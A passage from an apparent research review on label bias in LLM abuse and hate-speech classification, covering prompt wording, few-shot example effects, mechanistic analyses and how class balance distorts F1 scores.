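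The direct test of whether safety training pushes models towards "abusive" would be to give the same classification prompts to one model after each stage of its training. The closest study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), compared stages, but it measured the toxicity of the text that the models wrote, which tells us little about how they label text. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell after preference training, and neither change was significant. Safety training may push some models towards "abusive", but we can't yet use it to predict which way a given model will lean.

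### The wording of the task

A zero-shot prompt has few parts, and researchers have varied most of them, including the definition of the target class. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) assembled definitions from interchangeable clauses and tested them on three models. On HateCheck, a collection of synthetic test sentences, Llama-3-8B often called harmless sentences hateful. Adding a definition made these false alarms more frequent but reduced the number of hateful sentences it missed. Mistral-7B instead missed many hateful sentences, and adding a definition reduced its false alarms.

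The content of the definition also affects which class a model favours. Without a definition, Mistral misclassified 35% of HateCheck's misleading but harmless sentences. This fell to 28% with a definition that included a clause about implicit hate, and to 23% with one that instead made an exception for attacks on a person's character, ideas or opinions. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024), Llama 3 flagged more personal attacks under Wikipedia's definition than under two others that require the target to be a group. This is a sensible response to the wording, but it still changes the class balance of the predictions.

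The order of the questions has a smaller average effect. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers asked for the two labels either in separate prompts or together, with either one first. Compared with separate prompts, asking about offensive language first raised the share labelled hate speech by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and asking about hate speech first lowered it by 0.7. The 2.3-point effect varied between models with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect on any one model.

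Reiter and colleagues changed only the order of the questions and kept the definitions fixed. It is unknown whether the order of the class definitions has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the label words, but only to find the best prompt, and they didn't publish the differences. Reiter and colleagues' prompts also included a sample tweet with its labels to show the format, so they weren't strictly zero-shot.

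The other design choices in this experiment were whether to present tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether to ask for a confidence score. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, even though the tweets and definitions stayed the same.

The clearest experiment on the choice of label words is in *Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023), which used BERT and similar models that predate chat models and can fill in a missing word. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues added "This text is" to each text and compared the probabilities of two possible endings. With "positive" and "hateful", the average F1 was 0.49 for the hate class and 0.35 for the other. Replacing "hateful" with "offensive" raised F1 for the hate class to 0.64 and lowered it for the other to 0.19, while macro F1 stayed at 0.42. The paper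 gives no predicted-positive rates, but the most likely reason is that the models labelled many more texts as hate. A preference for certain words inside the network, which the next section covers, could produce this, but so could the broader meaning of "offensive".

Assigning the model a persona can have a much larger effect. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) told four models that they had one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, then asked them whether tweets were hate speech, yes or no. As an "ESFP", Qwen2.5-7B gave "yes" a higher score than "no" on all 20,620 tweets. As an "ENFP", which differs by one letter, it disagreed with those answers on 63% of the tweets, so it said "yes" to about 37%. The true share was about 7%, judging by the label frequencies that Zhang and colleagues give for the same dataset.

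Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 293 people, who labelled 20 tweets and reported their own personality types. ESFPs labelled the most tweets hateful, at 67.5%, while some types labelled fewer than half hateful. These differences were much smaller than the difference between the two Qwen personas. Few moderation prompts mention personality types, but many give the model a role, such as a content moderator or an expert in hate speech. This experiment is a reason to check how assigning such a role affects the class balance.

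### A lean, or a broader definition?

A model that applies the positive label too often may be using a broader definition than the annotators did. HatEval covers only hatred of immigrants and women. A model that flags a tweet attacking some other group is wrong by that standard, but it may be applying the ordinary meaning of "hate speech" correctly. In that case, the remedy would be a better description of the task, because the model has no general tendency to prefer the positive label.

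The strongest evidence that definitions matter comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026), which used a recent model, GPT-5.2, to find hostility towards immigrants in 25,974 German TikTok comments about immigration. With one overall question, the model flagged 30.2% of the comments. The study then split the task into the two questions that its human annotators answered: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. When a comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes, the rate fell to 21.8%.

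This is close to the 21.7% of the evaluation sample that human annotators labelled hostile, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the sample over-represents comments that the single question had flagged. Hakimi and colleagues drew about 40% of the sample from those comments, which make up 30.2% of the full set. The annotators confirmed 49% of those flags. Weighting the sample back to the original proportions gives a human rate of roughly 17%. By this estimate, with the single question GPT-5.2 labelled about 75% more comments hostile than the annotators would have, and with the two questions, which use the annotators' criteria, about 25% more.

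The remaining excess depended on the topic of the comment. On welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments with the single question and 34% with two, and the lower rate was about the same as the annotators'. The sampling exaggerates this improvement, because it favoured comments that the single question had flagged. On border control, the model's rate with two questions was still 49 points above the annotators'. Qwen3.5, an open model, exceeded the annotators' rate on that topic by 55 points. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to border vocabulary appearing alongside negative language, whatever position the comment takes.

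*Don't Go to Extremes* (2024, listed in the 2025 survey *Guardians and Offenders*), by Min Zhang, Jianfeng He and colleagues, found a similar fault in earlier LLMs, which were overly sensitive to mentions of certain social groups when detecting implicit hate speech. The border-control result suggests that recent models are still overly sensitive to certain subjects, although it involves a topic rather than mentions of a group.

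In other recent tests, models lean in both directions. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini relabelled 7,838 machine-written texts. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled non-hateful, and made the opposite change to 270. The LLM annotators of Bengali posts, by contrast, missed most of the hate. Among the seven models Reiter and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 used the hate label least, on 18.6% of the tweets, and the older GPT-4o mini used it most, on 39.8%. Newer models still lean, but there is no sign that they all lean towards "abusive".

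Giving models the annotators' own definition did not reliably help when Melis and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, though it should have if differing definitions were the whole explanation. Flan-T5's macro F1 rose on all three datasets, Mistral's fell on all three, and Llama-3's rose on one and fell on two. The largest drop was Llama-3's on HateCheck, from 0.85 to 0.77, but Melis and colleagues suspect that the model had seen that dataset in training, which would inflate its score without a definition. The drops also don't rule out a difference in definitions, because small models may be unable to follow a long one.

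HateCheck includes sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as one that calls anyone who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the sentences that oppose hate speech. No reasonable definition of hate speech covers them, so this error looks like a reaction to particular words. Because the error depends on the text, it is not a uniform preference for one label, and moving the cut-off would not fix it.

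Qwen answered "yes" to every tweet in the persona experiment, either because it leans strongly towards "yes" whatever the input or because it counts all offensive language as hate speech. Both explanations could fit because Yuan and colleagues had kept only tweets that annotators considered hateful or offensive. Adding harmless tweets would distinguish these explanations, since only a model with a strong lean towards "yes" would label those as hate speech too.

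Disagreement between annotators complicates the test. When Hakimi and colleagues piloted their task with the single question, their annotators barely agreed (a kappa of 0.175, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The question was too vague to produce a settled human definition against which to compare a model's answers. Agreement with the two questions was better but still moderate, and most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a portrayal was negative.

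A better experiment would vary the definition and the answer format independently on the same texts, including plainly harmless ones. Half the prompts would use the annotators' definition and half a broader one. Within each half, some prompts would ask whether the text is abusive and others whether it is harmless, with either "yes" and "no" or arbitrary letters as the answers. If the model has a broader definition of abuse, the extra texts it labels abusive should be borderline ones. There should be fewer of them under the annotators' definition, and reversing the question should not change them. If the model leans towards a particular answer, the excess labels should follow that answer when the question is reversed, and plainly harmless texts should be affected too. Fresh annotators who haven't seen the model's answers could then label the disputed texts under both definitions to check that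 the broader one covers them.

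## How do examples in the prompt move the balance?

Each example in a prompt shifts the model's label scores. The shift depends on how often a label appears, where it appears, which word stands for it, and how far the example contradicts what the model would have predicted. Some of these effects oppose one another, and their strength differs between models, so the same four examples can make one model label more comments as abusive and another label fewer.

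### Three biases in GPT-3

The standard account is *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3. Much of the analysis used the smallest GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, with four examples in the prompt. Reordering these examples could change the model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The paper traced this instability to three biases.

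Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often in the prompt. It's easiest to see when the prompt contains a single example, because GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. Adding one example can therefore reduce accuracy. On a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 strongly favoured "negative". Recency bias could also outweigh the majority label in the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, although half were positive.

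Common-token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its training text, and it doesn't require any examples in the prompt. In the 14-topic dataset, every topic was equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The more common a topic's name was on the web, the more often the model tended to predict it (a correlation of 0.67). The evidence for this bias is weaker than for the other two, because Zhao and colleagues changed the number and order of examples but only observed the word frequencies.

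*Mitigating Label Biases for In-Context Learning* (Fei et al., 2023) added domain-label bias, which comes from the vocabulary typical of a task's texts. According to Reif and Schwartz, Fei and colleagues estimated this bias by giving the model strings of random words from the test set. The strings have the task's vocabulary but no meaning, so an unbiased model should favour neither label. In abuse detection, a dataset full of slurs and names of ethnic groups could push a model towards "abusive" even for comments that only report or condemn abuse.

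### Do the labels have to be correct?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) gave the examples random labels and found that performance barely fell. The usual interpretation is that examples mainly show a model what the possible labels are, what the texts look like and how to format an answer.

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) reproduced this result but also found a case where the labels matter a great deal. In the main task, six base models (models without instruction tuning) of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters were given eight labelled descriptions of animals and then labelled new ones "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the dog descriptions fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog"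 label to zero with eight "cat" labels.

Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. If so, random labels would do little harm because they still include both answers, but a prompt with no abusive examples could stop a model from calling anything abusive. The effect may be weaker in chat models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the accuracy gap between one-label and balanced prompts shrank to 18 points when Liu used the model's normal chat format, though how much that format helped varied between model families.

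In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found that correct labels matter more when the label words have no useful meaning. They tested three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts with twelve examples, six from each class. They measured the margin, which is the label log-odds in favour of the correct answer. In one version, the labels were the natural words for the classes, such as "animal" and "food". In another, they swapped the two words throughout, so a sentence about an animal had the label "food".

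If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P is the part that follows the words' ordinary meaning, the two versions give

natural labels: R + P
swapped labels: R − P

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half the difference. Across the three models, R was between 2.7 and 2.9, and P was between 2.2 and 2.7. The examples and the meaning of the words contributed about equally, so they almost cancelled out when the labels were swapped.

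These figures suggest an explanation for the result of Min and colleagues. If the labels are random, the examples' effects should average out to roughly zero, but the label words keep their meaning. A margin of 2.2 still makes the correct label nine times as likely as the wrong one. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the model has no such meaning to use. In one experiment with six examples, Gao and Gao replaced a single sentence with one from the other class, making its label wrong, and the margin fell by 2.87.

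Because abuse detection normally uses meaningful labels, a few mislabeled examples should do less harm than a prompt that leaves out one of the classes.

### Label collapse

Guo and Yuan studied label collapse, where a model gives the same answer whatever the query, and isolated the effects of label words and example order. Two of their five models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, write text from left to right. The other three are diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several passes: LLaDA-8B-Base, its chat-tuned version LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and iLLaDA-8B-Base, which its developers trained from scratch on different data.

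The texts were film-review sentences or statements from XSTest, a set of safety test cases. The label words ranged from natural pairs such as "safe" and "unsafe" to irrelevant ones such as "circle" and "square". Guo and Yuan put the examples in four orders: alternating between the classes, all of one class followed by all of the other, blocks of three, and shuffled. When the number of examples was even, every order had the same number from each class. Each combination of model, label words, order and number of examples was a separate condition with 200 queries.

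The choice of label words can cause collapse by itself. For ten of the word pairs, the prompts contained the same film reviews and only the label words changed. With eight alternating examples, Llama-3 chose "kind" over "cruel" for 99% of the sentences, but "strong" over "weak" for only 59%. All five models almost always chose "circle" over "square". Even with "positive" and "negative", the natural labels for film reviews, four of the five models answered "positive" for 88% to 91% of the sentences.

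It's less clear why a particular word wins. Common-token bias predicts that the more frequent word should, but where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, it won in only 7 of 14 cases. The label scores without examples were a better guide. They already favoured the eventual winner in 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed (73%). When Guo and Yuan also removed the query, leaving only "Answer:", the scores favoured the winner in 28 of 37 cases (76%).

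In the other 12 combinations, the models collapsed in the opposite direction. Guessing would be right half the time, so a model's preference without examples helps predict the direction of collapse, but not reliably. Prediction was harder in a follow-up with four labels, where the models collapsed to the word they preferred without examples in 33% of the collapsed conditions, against 25% by chance.

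The reversal most relevant to content moderation involves the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Without examples, iLLaDA gave "safe" an average probability of 0.61. With four or more examples, it answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 conditions, although half of the queries were safe. The 0.61 comes from the label scores, because the models hardly ever wrote either label without examples. The examples therefore reversed a preference in iLLaDA's scores, which isn't quite the same as reversing its written answers.

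The order of the examples could also change which label most queries received. The table gives the share of queries that received the first label of each pair when the prompt contained eight examples, four from each class.

| Model and label words | Alternating | Blocks of three | All of the first class, then all of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, cat/dog | 82% | 47% | 17% |
| iLLaDA, clean/toxic | 43% | 20% | 1% |
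| LLaDA-8B-Base, safe/unsafe | 35% | 24% | 2% |
| iLLaDA, safe/unsafe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the same eight examples, LLaDA-8B-Instruct mostly answered "cat" when they were in one order and "dog" when they were in another. When the labels were "ancient" and "modern", grouping the examples by class moved all five models towards "modern", but this is weaker evidence because the results for that pair varied between versions of the experiment. Order made no difference when a model's preference was strong enough, as with iLLaDA's preference for "unsafe".

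The last column fits recency bias, since those prompts end with four examples of the second class. Other results contradict it. An alternating prompt with an odd number of examples ends on the first class and contains one extra example of it, so majority-label bias and recency bias should both produce more answers of that class. With "true" as the first class and "false" as the second, Llama-3 instead answered "true" less often. In prompts with ten or more examples, it answered "true" for 79% to 91% of the queries when the number of examples was even, and for 28% to 44% when it was odd.

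### Where in the network the bias appears

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces label scores. The logit lens applies the final output step to earlier layers to show which label the model would favour if it stopped there. Guo and Yuan found that in Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the label log-odds stayed near zero until the last few of 32 layers. In LLaDA-8B-Base, some word pairs, including "safe" and "unsafe", already had a large gap at the start, before the model had processed any context.

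The early gap suggests that some preferences come from the label words themselves. The late gaps are harder to interpret because a layer can contain a preference in a form that the output step can't decode. The logit lens therefore shows the layer at which a bias becomes decodable, but not its cause.

To find the cause of this bias, Liu used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. In Pythia-1B, an older base model, Liu took a prompt whose examples all had the label "cat" and replaced the attention outputs in three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the same as with the correct labels (0.443). The attention outputs in those layers therefore account for nearly all of the labels' effect.

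In Liu's logit-lens experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer was readable in the middle layers for almost all of the test items, even when every example in the prompt had the wrong label. By layer 14 of 16, it had disappeared. These experiments explain how a completely one-sided prompt can override a correct answer, but not why balanced prompts collapsed in the larger models that Guo and Yuan tested.

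### Recency and its opposite

Gao and Gao's interventions show how recency bias and its opposite can exist in the same model. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 heads copy labels to the query from earlier examples of the same class, giving more weight to recent examples. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of whichever label came last.

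Gao and Gao switched off 24 brakes by replacing their outputs with average values. This raised the margin by 1.39, and the model then preferred the most recent label. Doing the same to 24 random heads raised the margin by 0.22. With six examples and the brakes working, the model was biased against the most recent label. With twelve, the two groups roughly cancelled out on average, but reordering the examples still changed the margin by more than 1 in half of the prompts.

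*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that attention favours the most recent examples when a prompt has three, but spreads more evenly when it has ten. Many abuse-detection prompts have between three and ten examples, so a bias observed with one number of examples may not hold with another.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, also found a bias against recent labels, in a study based on two Qwen2.5 models. Their main finding concerns a different influence, which they call surprise:

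surprise = −log P(label | text, earlier examples)

The surprise is 0.11 if the model already gives the example's label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives the label only 0.1. Tan and colleagues added one example at a time to a fixed prompt and estimated how the model's overall preference for each label changed. On all four datasets, examples with more surprising labels pushed the model further towards those labels.

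Tan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as if it were weighing hypotheses about the task. If z is a hypothesis, e the text of the new example and y its label, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of any label y′ as

new P(y′) = old P(y′) + Cov[P(y′ | z), P(e, y | z)] / E[P(e, y | z)]

E and Cov are the average and covariance over the hypotheses that were plausible under the model before the example. When y′ is the example's label, the covariance is usually positive, because hypotheses that favour that label also make the example more likely. An unexpected example makes the denominator small and the change larger.

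The formula follows from Bayes' rule, but it is a conjecture that language models follow it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a surprising label doesn't guarantee a small denominator. They also varied surprise only by choosing different examples, which may have differed in other ways, such as ambiguity. The experiment shows that examples shift a model's preference and that surprise predicts the size of the shift, but not that surprise causes the shift.

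### Why balanced examples don't guarantee balanced answers

Giving each class the same number of examples removes majority-label bias and nothing else. The offset b, the part of the label log-odds that is the same for every text, also includes the preference for certain words and any difference in how strongly the examples push. As a rough model,

b = w + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

where w is the preference without examples and each p is the push from one example, positive for "abusive" and negative for "harmless".

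Suppose a prompt contains four examples that alternate between abusive and harmless, starting with an abusive one, and later examples push harder. Their pushes might be +0.5, −0.7, +0.9 and −1.2, which add up to −0.5. Starting with a harmless example instead reverses every sign, so the total is +0.5. If w is +0.3, the offset is −0.2 with the first order and +0.8 with the second, so the order decides which label the model favours. If w is +2, the offset is +1.5 or +2.5, and the model favours "abusive" either way.

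Guo and Yuan found both patterns: reversals where the word preference was weak, and collapse under every order where it was strong. In practice, though, the effects of the examples don't simply add up. How surprising each example is depends on the ones before it, and the attention heads in Gao and Gao's study compared each example with the query. A prompt that is balanced for one set of comments may therefore be unbalanced for another.

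### Testing the explanations on Tigrinya

In the Tigrinya experiment by Gaim and colleagues, the same kind of prompt shifted three models' predictions in different directions. The examples were balanced, so majority-label bias should not have shifted them either way.

Recency bias favours the label of the last example in the prompt. Gaim and colleagues describe an alternating order, and their template starts with an abusive comment and ends with a non-abusive one. The template appears to list only three examples, one abusive and two non-abusive, so a line may be missing. If the models saw only those three, majority-label bias would also favour "not abusive". Either way, recency bias should lead every model to label fewer comments as abusive.

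If more surprising examples have more influence, adding examples should shift each model away from the label it already favours. For a model that leans towards "abusive", the non-abusive examples should be more surprising, so the model should label fewer comments abusive. The reverse should hold for a model that leans towards "not abusive". The table compares these predictions with the changes in the share of comments labelled abusive. It leaves out GPT-4o with video context, whose estimated shares overlap, and LLaMA, most of whose answers with examples were invalid.

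| Model and input | Lean without examples | Recency predicts | Surprise predicts | Observed change in abusive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, comment only | Abusive | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| GPT-4o, comment only | Not abusive | Fewer | More | More |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, comment only | Not abusive | Fewer | More | More |
| Gemma-3 4B, with video context | Not abusive | Fewer | More | Fewer |
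| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with video context | Not abusive | Fewer | More | More |

Recency correctly predicts two of the five cases, its opposite three and surprise four. These results support surprise only modestly, partly because other explanations make the same predictions. Half of the test comments were abusive, so anything that made a model more accurate would also tend to bring its share of abusive labels closer to half. Surprise also doesn't explain why Gemma went so far past the halfway point, to 17%, or why it moved further from balance when it had video context.

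The results rule out a single bias that pushes every model in the same direction. Recency bias could still be stronger in Gemma, and a bias against recent labels stronger in the other two. Running the same prompt with the examples in reverse order would test this. If recency explains Gemma's shift, Gemma should label more comments abusive when the last example is abusive.

### A moved cut-off or a weaker classifier?

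Examples can move a model's cut-off, change how well its scores separate the classes, or do both. Zhao and colleagues describe a case where the cut-off was nearly all of the problem. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many sentences positive at the usual cut-off, a probability of 0.5. Raising it to 0.68, a log-odds shift of log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, would have given an accuracy of 94%. The scores separated the classes well, but the prompt and the model's own bias had made them all too high.

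Gemma's reversal on the Tigrinya comments is less simple, because the model also seems to have lost more than half of its ability to tell the classes apart. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate fell from 0.23 without examples to 0.10 with them. This difference is 0 for a constant classifier and 1 for a perfect one. On a test set with equal classes, it equals twice the accuracy minus one.

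Part of that loss comes from the cut-off, however. When a model labels almost nothing abusive, both rates are close to zero, and so is the difference between them. Signal detection theory can roughly separate this effect from weaker discrimination. If Gemma's discriminability had stayed at 0.63 while its criterion rose from −0.33 to 0.98, it would have caught 25% of the abusive comments and flagged 10% of the others, a difference of about 0.15. The change in cut-off therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the drop from 0.23 to 0.10, and weaker discrimination accounts for the rest.

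The shift in the cut-off is far too large to be chance, but some or all of the fall in Gemma's estimated discriminability could be. The estimate fell by 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.13 if the two sets of answers are independent. The calculation also assumes that the scores in both classes follow normal curves with the same spread. Gemma is an open model, so a researcher could avoid this assumption by reading its label probabilities and comparing the AUC under the two prompts.

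Four examples may also be too few to teach a model much about a task. In Gao and Gao's tests with invented label words, accuracy was about 20% with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. Real label words make the task easier, but two examples per class can still move the cut-off a long way while giving the model little information about where the boundary between the classes lies.

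GPT-4o's shift on the Tigrinya comments was almost entirely a change of cut-off, unlike Gemma's. A misplaced cut-off also accounted for most of the collapses that Guo and Yuan found.

### Do these findings apply to larger models?

All the experiments that changed a model's internals used small models. Gao and Gao's main models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Liu patched models with 1 billion. Gao and Gao found the same types of attention heads in one model family from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads that copied labels kept doing so after instruction tuning. Larger models therefore plausibly contain similar heads, but the balance between the copying heads and the mechanisms that restrain them could be different.

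There is better evidence that larger models show the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could still vary widely between sets of examples. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the shifts described earlier, are also much larger than the models Guo and Yuan tested. None of these results identifies the mechanism, and outside researchers can't inspect the attention heads of closed models.

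More examples usually help, up to a point. In Reif and Schwartz's tests of Llama-2, the relative spread in accuracy between classes was at least 0.6 with two or fewer examples. It fell to about 0.4 with eight, and sixteen brought little further improvement. The larger models had a smaller spread, but their average label probabilities were often less even.

Model size may also change how much the label words matter. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that only large models reliably follow examples whose labels contradict the words' ordinary meaning. If so, wrong labels in the examples could do more harm in a large model than in a small one, while a preference for certain label words might do less harm.

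Training matters as well as size. LLaDA-8B-Base and iLLaDA have the same number of parameters. Guo and Yuan gave both models the same twelve examples in blocks of three, using ten pairs of opposites as labels. LLaDA-8B-Base collapsed with six pairs and iLLaDA with none. But with "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, iLLaDA collapsed under every order, while LLaDA-8B-Base still distinguished some queries. A model's size therefore does not reliably predict which labels it will overuse, and a model that handles one pair of labels well may fail with another.

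## What does an F1 score hide when the class balance moves?

An F1 score depends on both the classifier and the share of positive items in the test set. When that share changes, the score can fall by more than half even if the model's error rates stay the same, and the ranking of two prompts can reverse. Test sets for abuse detection often contain as many abusive comments as harmless ones, which is rare in real comment sections. A prompt chosen for its F1 on a balanced test set may therefore be a poor choice for real comments.

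### What a constant classifier scores

A constant classifier learns nothing from the text, so its scores depend only on the prevalence, p. If it always answers "abusive", its recall is 1 and its precision is p, which gives

positive-class F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Its F1 for the harmless class is 0, so its macro F1 is half as large, p/(1 + p). If it always answers "not abusive", its positive-class F1 is 0 and its F1 for the harmless class is 2(1 − p)/(2 − p), which gives

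macro F1 = (1 − p) / (2 − p).

| True share abusive | Always "abusive": positive-class F1 | Always "abusive": macro F1 | Always "not abusive": macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 14.3% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 13% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

As abuse gets rarer, the macro F1 of a classifier that always answers "abusive" falls towards zero, while the macro F1 of one that never does rises towards 0.5. A macro F1 of 0.45 is well above both on a balanced test set, but when 14.3% of the examples are abusive, it is below the score for never answering "abusive".

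Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, ran a contest on detecting offensive language in five languages and included the majority-class baseline in the English ranking. One team finished below it, and the organisers suspected that the team had swapped its two labels by accident. The Danish test set had 41 offensive comments out of 329, for which the formula gives 0.4668. *LIIR at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports the same figure for the baseline.

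The formula can also be run backwards to check a dataset's class counts against a published score. The published Greek baseline of 0.4575 fits a test set with 242 offensive tweets out of 1,544, but the organisers list 425, so the baseline and that count can't describe the same test set.

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how F1 can hide a constant classifier. Of ten comments, five are harmless and five are abusive. One model labels all ten harmless. Another correctly labels three of the harmless comments and four of the abusive ones. Both models have an F1 of 0.67 for the harmless class, calculated as 2 × 5/(10 + 5) for the constant model and 2 × 3/(4 + 5) for the useful one. The difference shows in the F1 for the abusive class, which is 0 for the constant model and 0.73 for the useful one.

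Two models that err in opposite directions can also have the same positive-class F1. The model in the 100-comment example labelled 30 comments abusive, 14 of them correctly, and scored 0.56. A model that labelled only 12 comments abusive, 9 of them correctly, would also score 0.56. It would miss more than half of the abuse, whereas the first model missed less than a third but raised five times as many false alarms.

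The log-fault benchmark by Patel and colleagues shows how easily a constant answer can pass for a respectable result. Averaged over four datasets and three kinds of prompt, Mistral-Small had an F1 of 0.644 and Qwen2.5-14B had 0.560. Half of the incidents were anomalous, so always answering "anomaly" would have scored 0.667 and beaten both. Mistral-Small's near-constant answers without examples scored 0.67 or more on three datasets. (The published range goes up to 0.72, but the model's accuracy there was at most 50.7%, which can't produce an F1 above 0.67 on balanced data.)

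### Gemma at a realistic prevalence

Gemma's results on the Tigrinya comments show how class balance can affect a comparison between prompts. As calculated earlier, its true-positive rate fell from 0.74 without examples to 0.22 with four, and its false-positive rate fell from 0.50 to 0.12. To find enough abusive comments for a balanced test set, Gaim and colleagues selected most of their comments by searching for words related to a list of seed terms. Annotators labelled 65.2% of those comments abusive, compared with 14.3% in a control group of randomly sampled comments.

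Suppose Gemma's two error rates stay the same on 1,000 ordinary comments, of which 143 are abusive. Without examples, it catches about 106 of the abusive comments (0.74 × 143) and wrongly flags about 433 of the 857 harmless ones. With four examples, it catches about 31 abusive comments and wrongly flags about 103 harmless ones. These counts determine the F1 scores.

| Classifier | Positive-class F1, 50% abusive | Macro F1, 50% abusive | Positive-class F1, 14.3% abusive | Macro F1, 14.3% abusive |
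|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no examples | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, four examples | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Always "abusive" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Always "not abusive" | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.46 |

Macro F1 is higher without examples on the balanced test set, but higher with them at 14.3%. Positive-class F1 is higher without examples in both cases. A researcher who relies on macro F1 would therefore recommend a different prompt depending on how many harmless comments the test set contains, while one who relies on positive-class F1 would recommend the prompt without examples both times.

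Gemma's scores look worse when compared with those of constant classifiers, which give every item the same label. Without examples, its positive-class F1 on the balanced set is slightly lower than that of a model that labels everything abusive. With examples, its positive-class F1 is also lower than that model's when 14.3% of the items are abusive. Its macro F1 of 0.48 without examples is barely higher than that of a model that never flags anything.

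Macro F1 rises with the examples because Gemma then labels about the right number of comments abusive (134, compared with the true count of 143), even though only 31 of those 134 are abusive. Opitz explains that macro F1 is high when a classifier does well in every class, but also when its label counts resemble the dataset's. A classifier that labelled a random 14.3% of the comments abusive would have an expected macro F1 of about 0.50, higher than Gemma's score without examples.

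The two prompts' macro F1 scores cross when about 26% of the comments are abusive. Their positive-class F1 scores cross at about 4%, although small errors in the estimated rates would move that figure a lot. At such a low prevalence, both scores are below 0.12 and the difference between them hardly matters.

This calculation assumes that Gemma's error rates carry over from the test set to ordinary comments, and they may not. The search for seed-related words probably picked out harmless comments that resemble abuse, for example because they mention politics or religion. Gemma might flag fewer of the blander comments in a random sample. If both false-positive rates were halved, macro F1 at 14.3% would be 0.64 without examples and 0.59 with them, and the ranking would be the same as on the balanced set. The calculation shows that a change in class balance alone can reverse the ranking, but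 it doesn't establish which prompt would work better on YouTube.

### Danish comments at two class balances

In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on Danish comments at two class balances instead of calculating the effect. They ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eleven prompts each, on comments from DKHate, a corpus of 3,289 comments of which 425 are offensive. One test set had 85 comments, about half of them offensive, and the other had 329, with the same share of offensive comments as the corpus (about 13%). The F1 scores are for the offensive class.

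The baselines included ScandiBERT, a much smaller model trained on Scandinavian languages. After fine-tuning, it had the highest balanced F1 of the three BERT-type classifiers, 0.66, because it labelled every comment offensive. On the imbalanced set it scored 0.23, which is what any classifier that labels every comment offensive would get. Fine-tuned LLMs could show the same bias. On a larger balanced test set of 255 comments, Qwen2-7B had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

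The next table shows three of the LLMs before fine-tuning and without examples.

| Model and prompt | Precision, balanced | Recall, balanced | F1, balanced | Precision, 13% offensive | Recall, 13% offensive | F1, 13% offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
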